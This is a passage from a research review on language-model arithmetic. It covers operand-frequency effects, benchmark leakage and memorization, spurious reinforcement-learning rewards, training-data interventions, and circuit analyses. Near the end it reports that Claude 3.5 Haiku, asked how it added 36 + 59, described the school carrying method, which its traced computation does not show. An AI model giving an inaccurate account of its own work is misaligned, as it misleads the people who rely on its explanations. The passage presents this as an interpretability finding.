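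| Gemma 2B | The simpler one in ordinary language | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
| Phi-3.5-mini | The simpler one for code, only just significant | None specific to the model |

With either code prompt, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that the models had usually chosen the right operations and then miscalculated, since a program that multiplies 97 by 86 is no harder to write than one that multiplies 12 by 11. The researchers say that these calculation errors should not count as reasoning errors, but their measure does not separate the size of the numbers from their rarity.

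Larger numbers may also make models worse at choosing which operations to use. The re-analysis cites Shrestha and colleagues (2025), who put much larger numbers into GSM8K problems and found that models often reasoned worse. Having a program do the calculation was therefore not always enough.

### Leaked problems

Changing the numbers in a word problem can lower a model's accuracy because the model memorized the original from leaked test problems or because it is weak on certain numbers. Memorization should lower accuracy on all the new versions, even those with small numbers, and the model will sometimes give the old answer. If the model is instead weak on certain numbers, its accuracy should drop only where they occur and should recover when a program does the calculation.

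Zhang and colleagues removed most of the difference in numbers by creating a new problem set, GSM1k. Human authors at Scale AI wrote 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. After checking for errors, the researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems, compared with 4.07 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. GSM1k was therefore probably no harder than GSM8K.

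The largest drops in score from GSM8K to the new problems were 8 percentage points, and Phi-2 dropped by 6. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some models had memorized test problems, although training on close imitations of GSM8K could have a similar effect.

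Even so, Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems. Leakage had inflated its score by a few points, but most of its correct answers did not depend on having seen the problem. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. The researchers doubt that its developers kept the test data out of that model alone. They think it is more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

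Later tests also examine which wrong answers models give. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes NumEdit, a test that changes one number in a problem the model has already solved and checks whether the model still gives the original answer. *GeoLaux* (2025) reports a similar check on 159 geometry problems. Accuracy did not change significantly with new numbers, and the models almost never gave the old answers. Neither leakage nor sensitivity to particular numbers seems to have mattered much, at least for those problems.

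Other benchmarks change more than the numbers. *ReverseMath* (2026) pairs problems that share a context but ask for different quantities, on the grounds that a correct final answer could come from either reasoning or memory. *MatheMagic* (2025) generates questions at test time from made-up mathematical rules, so memorized answers don't help. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models largely coped with changes in wording and format, and irrelevant information caused only GPT-4o mini to collapse. These benchmarks test whether a model copes with changes to a problem, but they do not sort problems by how common their numbers are in training text.

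### Contaminated benchmarks in reinforcement learning

Leaked problems can also mislead researchers studying how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In 2025 several teams reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random or wrong.

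To find out why, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they completed the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems they completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
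| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This tests verbatim memorization, and it works here because a problem's text is much longer than its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release. The model had evidently seen many of the older problems, probably with solutions.

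Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the training algorithm's limit on how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, the upper bound for a token with probability 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower bound has any effect. The result is a net upward push on tokens that are already likely. For a token at 0.5, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen answers that were already likely, such as memorized ones. The base models also scored much better when the researchers left out the standard chat format, so part of the apparent gain came from learning to handle that format during training.

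The team generated random calculations as a clean comparison, using 1 to 20 steps and whole numbers up to 100, along with their squares, cubes and fractions. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps increased. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains. These results fit the leakage explanation but don't rule out others, because the new problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500 and the team gave partial rewards for close answers.

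The model had almost certainly never seen the full calculations, but it had probably seen single steps such as 45². Wu and colleagues did not sort these problems by number frequency to see whether the model made more errors on the rarer numbers, though the small range of operands would make this possible.

### Written-out addition in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a better model for such a test because its training data is public. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton tested three successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. Dalton used 128 addition problems each for two-, four- and six-digit numbers. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked for the steps as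 well.

With both prompts combined, the three versions got 97.7% to 99.6% of the two-digit sums right. The table gives the other main results as percentages.

| Latest stage of training | Six-digit sums | Answer only | With written steps | Answer in usual order | Answer in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 68.2 | 79.1 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 22.7 |
| Preferences | 60.4 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 43.8 |
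| Reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 86.9 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 56.9 |

Written steps significantly improved accuracy only in the final version, by 6.2 points. This gain was not significantly larger than in the version trained only on example answers, so it is not good evidence that reinforcement learning made the steps more useful. The comparison also leaves out problems where either response reached the 2,048-token limit. The final version often did not finish its answers, so only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems remained. Its accuracy with written steps would be lower if unfinished answers counted as wrong.

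Accuracy was 29 to 59 points lower when the model had to write the answer from right to left. This is surprising because reverse order should suit addition. Someone who adds on paper starts with the units and carries to the left, so the last digit is ready first, while writing the first digit first requires knowing all the carries in advance. Different sums in the two samples may explain some of the drop, but hardly all of it.

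Tokenization is one possible reason. Olmo 3 mostly handles digits in groups of three, so to reverse 414,326 it has to split tokens it normally writes whole. Another possible reason is that it was trained on far fewer reversed answers, since people rarely write them. The operands were in their usual form, so their frequency cannot explain the loss.

The results on carries would also be odd for a model that added column by column. Sums in which a carry runs through every column were the easiest, with 96.8% to 100% accuracy. The hardest, with 65.6% to 73.8%, had digits that suggested carries but did not form a long chain. Some long-chain sums may be easy because they are so regular. One of them, 9999 + 1 = 10000, was the only four-digit sum in the test that also appeared in Olmo 3's public post-training data.

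Dalton searched 2.6 million records of the post-training data for 98 different sums of each length and found 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit sums. The model may therefore have recalled equations for some of its correct two-digit answers, but most of its correct answers to longer sums could not have come from equations in that data. Counting numbers only in the pretraining corpus would also miss some of the arithmetic a current model was trained on. Dalton did not search that corpus, so the study does not show whether the errors involved rarer numbers.

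### Why written steps might weaken the frequency effect

A model that multiplies 23 by 18 in writing can split the problem into 20 × 18 and 3 × 18. If it goes digit by digit, it needs only the 100 products of single digits, all of which are common in training text. The written steps then contain fewer rare combinations than the question. For a model with three-digit tokens, the steps can also turn an uncommon token such as 487 into the familiar digits 4, 8 and 7, though the model still has to read 487 correctly to split it.

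Written steps can help only if the final answer follows from them, and in Olmo 3 it largely does. The steps can even override an answer that the model would otherwise have got right. Dalton gave two versions of the model ten problems that both had answered correctly without steps, this time adding complete working that led to a wrong answer. The version trained on example answers repeated the wrong answer every time, and the final version did so seven times. On a set of easy sums, the earlier version was right 99% of the time without steps but only 89% of the time after reading its own working.

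Small differences in accuracy per step also compound over longer working. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time with common numbers and 99% of the time with rare ones. Over 8 steps, its accuracy is 96% with common numbers and 92% with rare ones. Over 40 steps, it is 82% and 67%. Writing out steps may therefore reduce the effect of frequency in a single multiplication, but the effect may return in a long problem unless the model checks its work.

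Frequency may also affect which steps a model can carry out. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues, who represented multi-step problems as graphs of smaller calculations. When a model answered correctly, complete parts of the problem's graph had appeared in its training data much more often than when it answered incorrectly. So a model may depend on having seen particular sequences of steps, even when it writes them out.

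Extended reasoning helps models with hard calculations. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did very well at addition with or without it. On multiplication and division, no model without extended reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how close answers were to the correct values. Scores improved only with extended reasoning, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

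Nobody appears to have measured whether written steps reduce the effect of operand frequency. The nearest evidence is the o1 test, which compared a familiar formula with an unfamiliar one but did not vary the numbers. Ni (August 2026) describes language models that can prove theorems and reach state-of-the-art results on Olympiad-level problems, and puts the accuracy of leading models on GSM8K above 95%. Those results do not measure the operand effect, because the tests do not compare common and rare numbers in otherwise similar problems, and a hard problem may need little arithmetic.

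One could measure this directly with Olmo 3 by counting numbers in its pretraining and post-training data, matching common and rare operands for size, and giving the model the same problems with and without written steps. Two-digit addition would be too easy, because error rates of 0.4% to 2.3% limit the gap to between 4 and 23 points. Multiplication, or addition with four or more digits, would produce more errors to compare. Unfinished answers would need to be counted separately.

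## Experiments that change the training data

An experimenter who changes the training text can pick numbers at random and make them more common. A random choice does not depend on a number's size, roundness or factors, or on any confounder that nobody thought to measure. If the retrained model does better on the chosen numbers, the cause is therefore either the change in the text or chance.

Retraining a large model to test a change in its training data costs too much, so researchers train small models from scratch, repeat a short stretch of a larger model's training, or estimate the effect of a change without making it, as influence functions do. In 2022, Elazar and others proposed a causal framework that uses existing models and data to estimate how much statistics such as co-occurrence counts affect a model's factual answers. This takes little computation because it avoids retraining,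 but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumptions about what else affects the answers.

### Retraining from a checkpoint

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a method that avoids retraining a model from scratch. They first select test items that show the behaviour of interest, such as facts that a model gets wrong at one saved checkpoint and right at the next. They then search the text used for training between the two checkpoints for documents that match those items. Finally, they change or replace the matching documents and repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint, keeping all the other documents in their original order.

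The researchers used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and repeated only 500 or 150 training steps. They first tested facts that link two names, such as France and Paris. To suppress learning of a fact, they replaced every document in those steps that mentioned both names, which affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

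Co-occurrence therefore does cause some of the learning, which correlations could only suggest. The ability that remained is harder to interpret, because the models had already read earlier documents that the researchers left unchanged, and they may also have combined information from separate documents. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed the learning completely, but this required replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. In the opposite experiment, the researchers took documents with both names from the next stretch of training and showed them to the models earlier. Accuracy on facts the models had not yet learned rose, though not to 100%.

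Multiple-choice questions can rarely be reduced to two names, so the researchers used keywords to find the 1,000 documents that best matched each question and its answer, and replaced those. Accuracy fell by 12.7 to 41.5 percentage points but again stayed well above guessing. Before the replacements it was between 78.0% and 89.8%, even though the researchers had chosen only questions that the model had learned. Repeating the same training on the same text gives slightly different results each time, so they ran every condition three or five times to avoid mistaking noise for an effect.

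In another experiment, the team swapped male and female pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, which reduced the models' gender bias. None of the experiments involved arithmetic, where removing documents may have less effect because a model can calculate an answer it has never seen. Removing every document that mentions 23 would also remove a large part of the corpus, but swapping one number for another, as the team did with pronouns, would change much less of it.

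### From memorizing to generalizing

The classic experiments on held-out arithmetic use modular addition, which wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17. In a common setup, a small network trains repeatedly on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs.

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that such networks often answer every training problem correctly long before they do well on held-out problems, a delay known as grokking. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) sums up this work and notes that the number of training steps needed to generalize grows quickly as the share of problems used for training shrinks. So a correct answer to a training problem may come from memory early on and from a procedure later, once the network has formed circuits for it.

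With too few training problems, a network may not generalize at all in the time available. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model had to train on about a quarter of 3,481 possible additions before it could solve the rest. Web text probably includes most of the multiplication table's pairs of small numbers but few of its pairs of large ones. A model could then have a working procedure for small numbers and rely on memory elsewhere, which would look like an effect of frequency. This is a conjecture, because the modular addition experiments repeat every training pair equally often.

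The share of possible problems a model needs to see in training also depends on how it solves them. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on 90,000 problems with numbers of up to three digits. That is less than 5% of the 2,001,000 possible problems in the four basic operations, counting 23 × 18 and 18 × 23 as one. The model wrote out its steps in Indonesian, working from left to right, and answered more than 80% of 10,000 new problems correctly.

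The model cannot have recalled these new equations whole, but it probably recalled the smaller calculations inside them. Nearly all the single-digit calculations in the test problems must have appeared many times in training. Early in training, the model already wrote its steps in the right order but made many mistakes in sums and products of small numbers. Its accuracy on whole problems rose from under 10% to about 60% as these mistakes became rarer.

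### Addition mixed into web text

Large models learn arithmetic from examples scattered through ordinary text. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) imitated this by adding addition problems to web pages. Each stretch of about 500 tokens ended with either one problem or four, so arithmetic made up 2% or 7% of the tokens. The numbers went up to 999, each with its own token, and none of the test problems appeared in training, even with the two numbers swapped.

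The study is mainly about a geometric prior, an extra term in the training objective that pushes the model's representations of numbers towards the shape of a helix. But the comparison models, trained without this term, show how well ordinary next-token prediction teaches addition. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems averaged over all of training, so a model that learns slowly scores lower.

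| Arithmetic (% of tokens) | Parameters | Training tokens | Without the prior (%) | With the prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 million | 300 million | 18.4 | 69.9 |
| 2 | 190 million | 300 million | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 505 million | 300 million | 24.4 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 53 million | 1.2 billion | 68.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 | 53 million | 300 million | 66.1 | 88.9 |
| 7 | 1.07 billion | 300 million | 53.3 | 89.4 |

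Without the prior, the smallest model did about equally well with four times as much text (68.7%) and with four problems per stretch of text instead of one (66.1%). Each change raises the number of addition problems to about 2.3 million, so the number of problems seems to have mattered more than their share of the text.

At the end of training, the smallest model without the prior solved 93.9% of held-out problems in the 7% setting, and 76.6% of those with two three-digit numbers. In the 2% setting, it solved 17.2% and 2.8%, respectively. These runs used a learning rate better suited to training with the prior. A model that only recalled whole equations would have failed on nearly all the held-out problems.

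A model trained on too few problems can end up doing little more than memorizing them. Hong and colleagues took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B and trained it further on 7,000 additions, 0.7% of those possible with numbers up to 999. Without the prior, it got every training problem right but only 0.8% of the held-out ones. For a typical training pair, the counterfactual memorization score (the drop in accuracy when that pair is left out of training) must have been close to 1. They also calculated that answering with the sum of the nearest training pair would be right 6.1% of the time, so a few correct answers to new problems are not evidence that a model has learned a procedure for addition.

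OLMo 2 7B learned addition from a small set of examples more easily after more pretraining on general text. After the same further training on 1,500 two-digit sums, the checkpoint from 9 billion tokens got 5.3% of new sums right, the one from 42 billion got 18.0%, and the one from 84 billion got 56.6%. The additional text may have taught the model to recognize numbers better, or it may just have contained more arithmetic.

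In the web-text experiment, 5% of the problems came from a fixed pool of 525 number pairs that recurred throughout training. In the 2% setting, each of these pairs appeared about 56 times, while the average pair of three-digit numbers appeared less than once. Comparing accuracy on these pairs with accuracy on similar pairs outside the pool would show how much repeating an equation helps, but Hong and colleagues don't report accuracy on the recurring pairs separately.

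The prior itself provides some evidence that poor recognition of numbers holds back arithmetic. It helped only when each number had its correct place on the helix. With the places shuffled, there was no gain in the 2% setting, and accuracy fell by 23.6 points in the 7% setting. The prior also improved addition when the researchers applied it only to numbers in the web text, not to those in the problems. So a better representation of a number in ordinary text can carry over to arithmetic, as one version of the frequency account requires. But the researchers supplied that representation, so the result does not show that a model forms a better one by reading the number more often.

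### Leaving out a number

A held-out pair consists of numbers the model has added in other problems. A number that has never appeared in any calculation is harder to use. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small model correctly answered all unseen single-digit sums, such as 5 + 7, but scored 0% on additions that included numbers from 10 to 19.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 problems that add and subtract two to four single digits. The problems left out the number zero, so the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10. The models learned these problems but could not solve new ones containing zero. Pretraining on English text did not help, nor did using open models with a billion parameters and new tokens for the digits.

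The team then added between 1 and 1,024 problems containing zero to the training data. A model first trained on English text without digits or mathematical symbols got more than 60% of problems containing zero right with 64 added examples, and more than 90% with 1,024. Each other digit appeared in roughly 3,000 problems, so the model needed far fewer examples of zero than it had of the others. A model without the English training needed about twice as many examples to do equally well.

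This experiment shows that training on more examples of an operand can raise accuracy on it. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of examples only for zero, so the size of the effect may differ for other digits. They also left each of the other digits out of training in turn. The models did best on omitted digits in the middle of the range and worst on 0 and 9, or on 0 and 7 in base 8. None of the omitted digits appeared as an operand in training, so operand frequency cannot explain these differences.

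Hong and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of practicing addition with a number from the effect of being familiar with it. They removed about 50 three-digit numbers from every addition problem but left them in the web text. In the first set of runs, models without the prior correctly answered 21% of problems containing one of these numbers. In the second set, which tested only omitted numbers from 700 to 999, accuracy never exceeded about 11%, even with four times as much training. When the prior was kept on until the end, accuracy was 98.9%. When the prior gave an omitted number the position of another number, most models answered as if they had read that other number.

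These models could add, but they had not learned the values of the omitted numbers from ordinary text. GPT-J may still have learned to recognize rare numbers, as Razeghi and colleagues supposed, because the Pile is about 700 times larger than the 300 million tokens used in most of these runs. The higher score in the first set suggests that models did better with omitted numbers below 700. These numbers are also more common in web text, so their frequency and their size could explain the difference equally well.

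### Changing the mix of problems

Other researchers have changed how often particular kinds of problem appear. If both numbers are chosen at random from 0 to 999, only one problem in 10,000 has two single-digit numbers. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that models learned addition clearly better when the training data contained more short numbers, or when each number of carries appeared equally often. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that a model's errors became smaller when the researchers made rare cases more common, such as sums in which a carry runs through every column (54321 + 45679 = 100000). The longest chains of carries occur in only about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit sums.

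Models can sometimes solve kinds of problems that are rare in their training data. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models trained on random numbers up to 999 remained mostly accurate on sums such as 999 + 999, where every column has the largest possible carry. Their accuracy on such sums fell as the number of operands increased from two to four.

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) changed the frequency of the numbers themselves. When every number up to a million is equally likely, nine in ten have six digits. The researchers instead made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, so a number's frequency was proportional to 1/N, as in Benford's law. Accuracy at finding the largest number that divides both operands had ranged from 61% to 97%, depending on the number base, and rose to between 94% and 99%. A skew towards small numbers like the one in natural text can therefore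 help a model learn an operation. But every number in these training sets was part of a problem, so the experiment tested how often the model practised with a number, not how often it saw the number in other text.

### A direct test

To test whether mentions of a number outside calculations matter, an experimenter would keep the worked arithmetic constant and change only the rest of the text.

The test needs pairs of similar numbers, such as 463 and 467, which are both prime and can each have a single token. The experimenter makes two corpora from the same web text. In corpus 1, 463 replaces 467 in nine tenths of the ordinary passages that contain 467. If the two numbers were equally common to begin with, 463 is now 19 times as common as 467. In corpus 2, 467 replaces 463 in the same way. The experimenter removes existing calculations with either number from both corpora, then adds the same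 new addition problems to each. In these problems, 463 and 467 appear equally often and are paired with the same numbers. Some replacements will produce nonsensical dates or prices, but about equally often in each corpus.

After training several models on each corpus, the experimenter tests them on problems kept out of both. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of models trained on corpus 1 and corpus 2, the effect of frequency is

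F = ½ × [(A₁(463) − A₁(467)) + (A₂(467) − A₂(463))].

Suppose the models trained on corpus 1 get 80% right on 463 and 74% on 467, and those trained on corpus 2 get 70% and 82%. Then F is ½ × (6 + 12) = 9 points. 467 is also 3 points easier on average, but this cancels out because each number is the common one in one of the corpora. Averaging F over many pairs would give the effect of ordinary mentions in general.

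A second version of the experiment would keep the ordinary text unchanged and add more practice problems for one number in each pair, as Zeng and colleagues did for zero. The four accounts of a correct answer predict different results on the held-out problems.

| Account | More ordinary mentions, same practice | More practice, same ordinary mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the whole equation | No change, since held-out problems stay wrong | No change, since held-out problems stay wrong |
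| Association between numbers | Accuracy changes only if the swaps put the operands near the answer more often; wrong answers shift towards numbers often found beside the common operand | Few held-out problems become right; wrong answers shift towards answers from the practice problems |
| Procedure that works better on familiar numbers | Higher accuracy on the common number, if ordinary mentions make it familiar | Higher accuracy on the number with more practice |
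| Procedure that works equally well on all numbers | No change | No change once the model has learned to add |

If the original correlation came entirely from the size or difficulty of the numbers, F would also be zero. Like Δ, F is close to zero when nearly all answers are right or wrong, so the experimenter should also record the probability of the correct answer. The test problems need to follow a passage of text, as they do in training. Hong and colleagues found that accuracy was low and erratic when they put problems at the start of a sequence, even for models that scored almost perfectly in the usual position.

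The toolkit by Marques and colleagues suggests another control. It pairs each rule a model has to learn with a set of answers that fall in the same range but follow no rule. A model trained on those answers can get held-out problems right only by chance or through remembered answers, and the score for the real rule has to beat that model's score.

No one ran this test in the experiments described here. Hong and colleagues came closest by leaving some numbers out of the addition examples, but their models then had no practice adding those numbers, and the researchers did not vary how often the numbers appeared in the web text. A version with small models should be affordable, since their whole project took at least 3,350 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors used for training). For a larger model, one could apply the checkpoint method of Nadkarni and colleagues to OLMo 2 7B between 42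 and 84 billion tokens into training, when its ability to learn new sums was improving quickly.

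## What the network computes when it does arithmetic

In the retraining experiments, models were evaluated by their answers, but researchers can also look inside a trained network to find which parts produce an answer. A network that stores equations should have parts that matter for 23 × 18 and for almost nothing else. In a network that works by partial rules, each part should matter for a class of problems, such as those with answers ending in 4. A network that runs a general algorithm would use the same parts in the same order for every problem.

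These designs would fail on rare numbers in different ways. A table of answers lacks any equation that was missing from the training text. A rule for numbers between 20 and 30 is learned from examples of all of them, so it would do worse on 23 only if it responded weakly to that number. A general algorithm would do worse on 23 only if the model represented the number poorly, as some models do with a few numbers.

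### Tracing an answer to its neurons

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. They ran a model on 226 − 68 and on another problem, such as 21 + 17, then copied the activity of a single component from the second run into the first. If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the component helps produce the answer. The set of components that matter for a task is called a circuit.

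The researchers studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the model with the large frequency gaps. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average activity, the score of the correct answer stayed at 96% of its normal level, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component fixed. In each layer that produces the answer, about 200 neurons (1.5%) accounted for most of the computation.

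### Many narrow rules

The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of operands. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those results. Others respond to even operands, to particular digits or remainders, or to two equal operands. Several of these rules together can give the answer, although no single rule does. For example, only 158 lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

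A program sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply. These results are hard to reconcile with a table of separate equations, because no neuron in such a table would serve a whole class of problems.

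Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", but they also describe the mechanism as "a combination of many memorized rules". These are compatible, because a model can learn a rule from its training text and apply it to a problem the text didn't contain.

The labels are looser than the 91% figure suggests, and the switching-off experiments are better evidence. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated it most. Familiar numbers or individual equations could explain some of the rest. The program also tested each neuron against many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, which makes a loose match easier to find.

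To see why the method fails, the researchers compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable rule neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Some neurons do not respond to every number their rule covers. If they missed rare numbers more often than common ones, rare numbers would be at a disadvantage, but the researchers did not check which numbers the neurons missed.

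In Pythia-6.9B, the rules were the main source of correct answers at every checkpoint from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Biderman and colleagues found that the gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers widened over much of the same period in other Pythia models. The gap therefore seems more likely to have opened as one mechanism developed than because the models switched from recall to calculation. The evidence is indirect, since nobody measured the gap and the rules in the same model.

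The study also provides little evidence about larger products, because it used only problems with answers that fit in one token, which for GPT-J meant answers up to 520. About a fifth of the 10,000 multiplications in Razeghi and colleagues' test have answers that small.

### Addition by rotation

For addition, the rules may be parts of a more unified method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Their hidden states place each number on a line according to its size and also on several circles, like the hands of clocks that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. For a number a, the representation is a weighted combination of nine values: a itself, and for each period T

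cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The researchers call this shape a generalized helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the dial with period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95. 195 has the same position, but the line for size separates the two.

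In GPT-J, the process has four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test the first step, the researchers replaced the hidden state for an operand with its nine-value approximation. At the best layer, the approximation had 86% of the full hidden state's effect on the correct answer's score. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Numbers left out of the fitting still fell between their neighbours, as expected if the model represents numbers on a shared scale rather than as unrelated entries.

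The third step is the least certain. A standard identity gives the cosine of a sum of angles,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and the MLPs may calculate something equivalent. Kantamneni and Tegmark could show that the helix of the sum appears in these layers but could not isolate the calculation that produces it. The helix of the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

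The account fits multiplication less well. When the task was to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix had only 66% of the effect of the complete hidden state, less than a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions. GPT-J's largest frequency gaps were in multiplication, so frequency mattered most in a part of its arithmetic that researchers understand less well.

A rotation method could tolerate some error in how a model represents a rare number. Suppose the model adds 36 and 59 using only the dials with periods 10 and 100, and reads them perfectly. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the first dial and 3.6° apart on the second. If 59 were 5° too far round on both, the second dial would point to about 96.4, but the first would still be closest to a final 5, so the answer would be 95. An error of more than 18° on the first dial would change the last digit, and one of more than 18° on the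 second could shift the answer by ten. Rare operands should then produce answers wrong by 1 or 10, unlike the errors expected from association between numbers. Llama 3 8B's tendency to miss sums by a multiple of 10 or 100 fits the rotation account, but the study of those errors did not sort them by frequency. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger operands, which also tend to be rarer.

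The rules and the rotation may be two descriptions of the same circuit. A neuron that follows a cosine with period 10 and becomes active only near its peak behaves like a rule for sums that end in a certain digit, while one that follows a cosine with period 100 behaves like a rule for a range of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's most important neurons using such waves, and the simplified neurons kept roughly 75% of the accuracy of the real ones. Researchers still disagree about how well the components fit together and how much of the network's behaviour this description leaves out.

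The same mechanism also seems to handle problems that do not look like sums. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A stored equation such as "8 + 6 = 14" could supply the middle step, but completing familiar strings would not explain why the model uses that equation for a question about months.

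### A newer model that writes one digit at a time

Most circuit studies use models that write the whole answer as a single token. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers digit by digit. It looked for directions in the hidden state that control the answer, so that copying their values from one problem to another also transfers the answer. Copying the values of the 11 directions most like clock dials gave only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rotation account may therefore describe some models much better than others.

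Gemma also seems to represent the whole answer before it writes the first digit. The researchers separated the directions that determine the next digit from those that do not. Changing the second group hardly affected the next digit. But when two answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 58, the change switched the second digit to that of the other answer in 77.6% of cases. A model that only associated each digit with the text before it would not need to represent the second digit so early. However, the experiment shows more about how the model holds an answer than about how it finds one.

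### Two paths to 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced a two-digit sum through one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of units called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognize. For 36 + 59, the main features form two paths that run in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
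2. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results meet. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The researchers checked the paths by suppressing features in the real model. Without the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. Without the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a final 2, so this description of the paths is not exact. When asked how it found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying a 1, which the trace does not show. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated.

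The last-digit path contains a small table, and there is a mathematical reason for this. A feature adds up a contribution from each operand, say g(a) + h(b), and becomes active when the total is above zero. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Because

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)],

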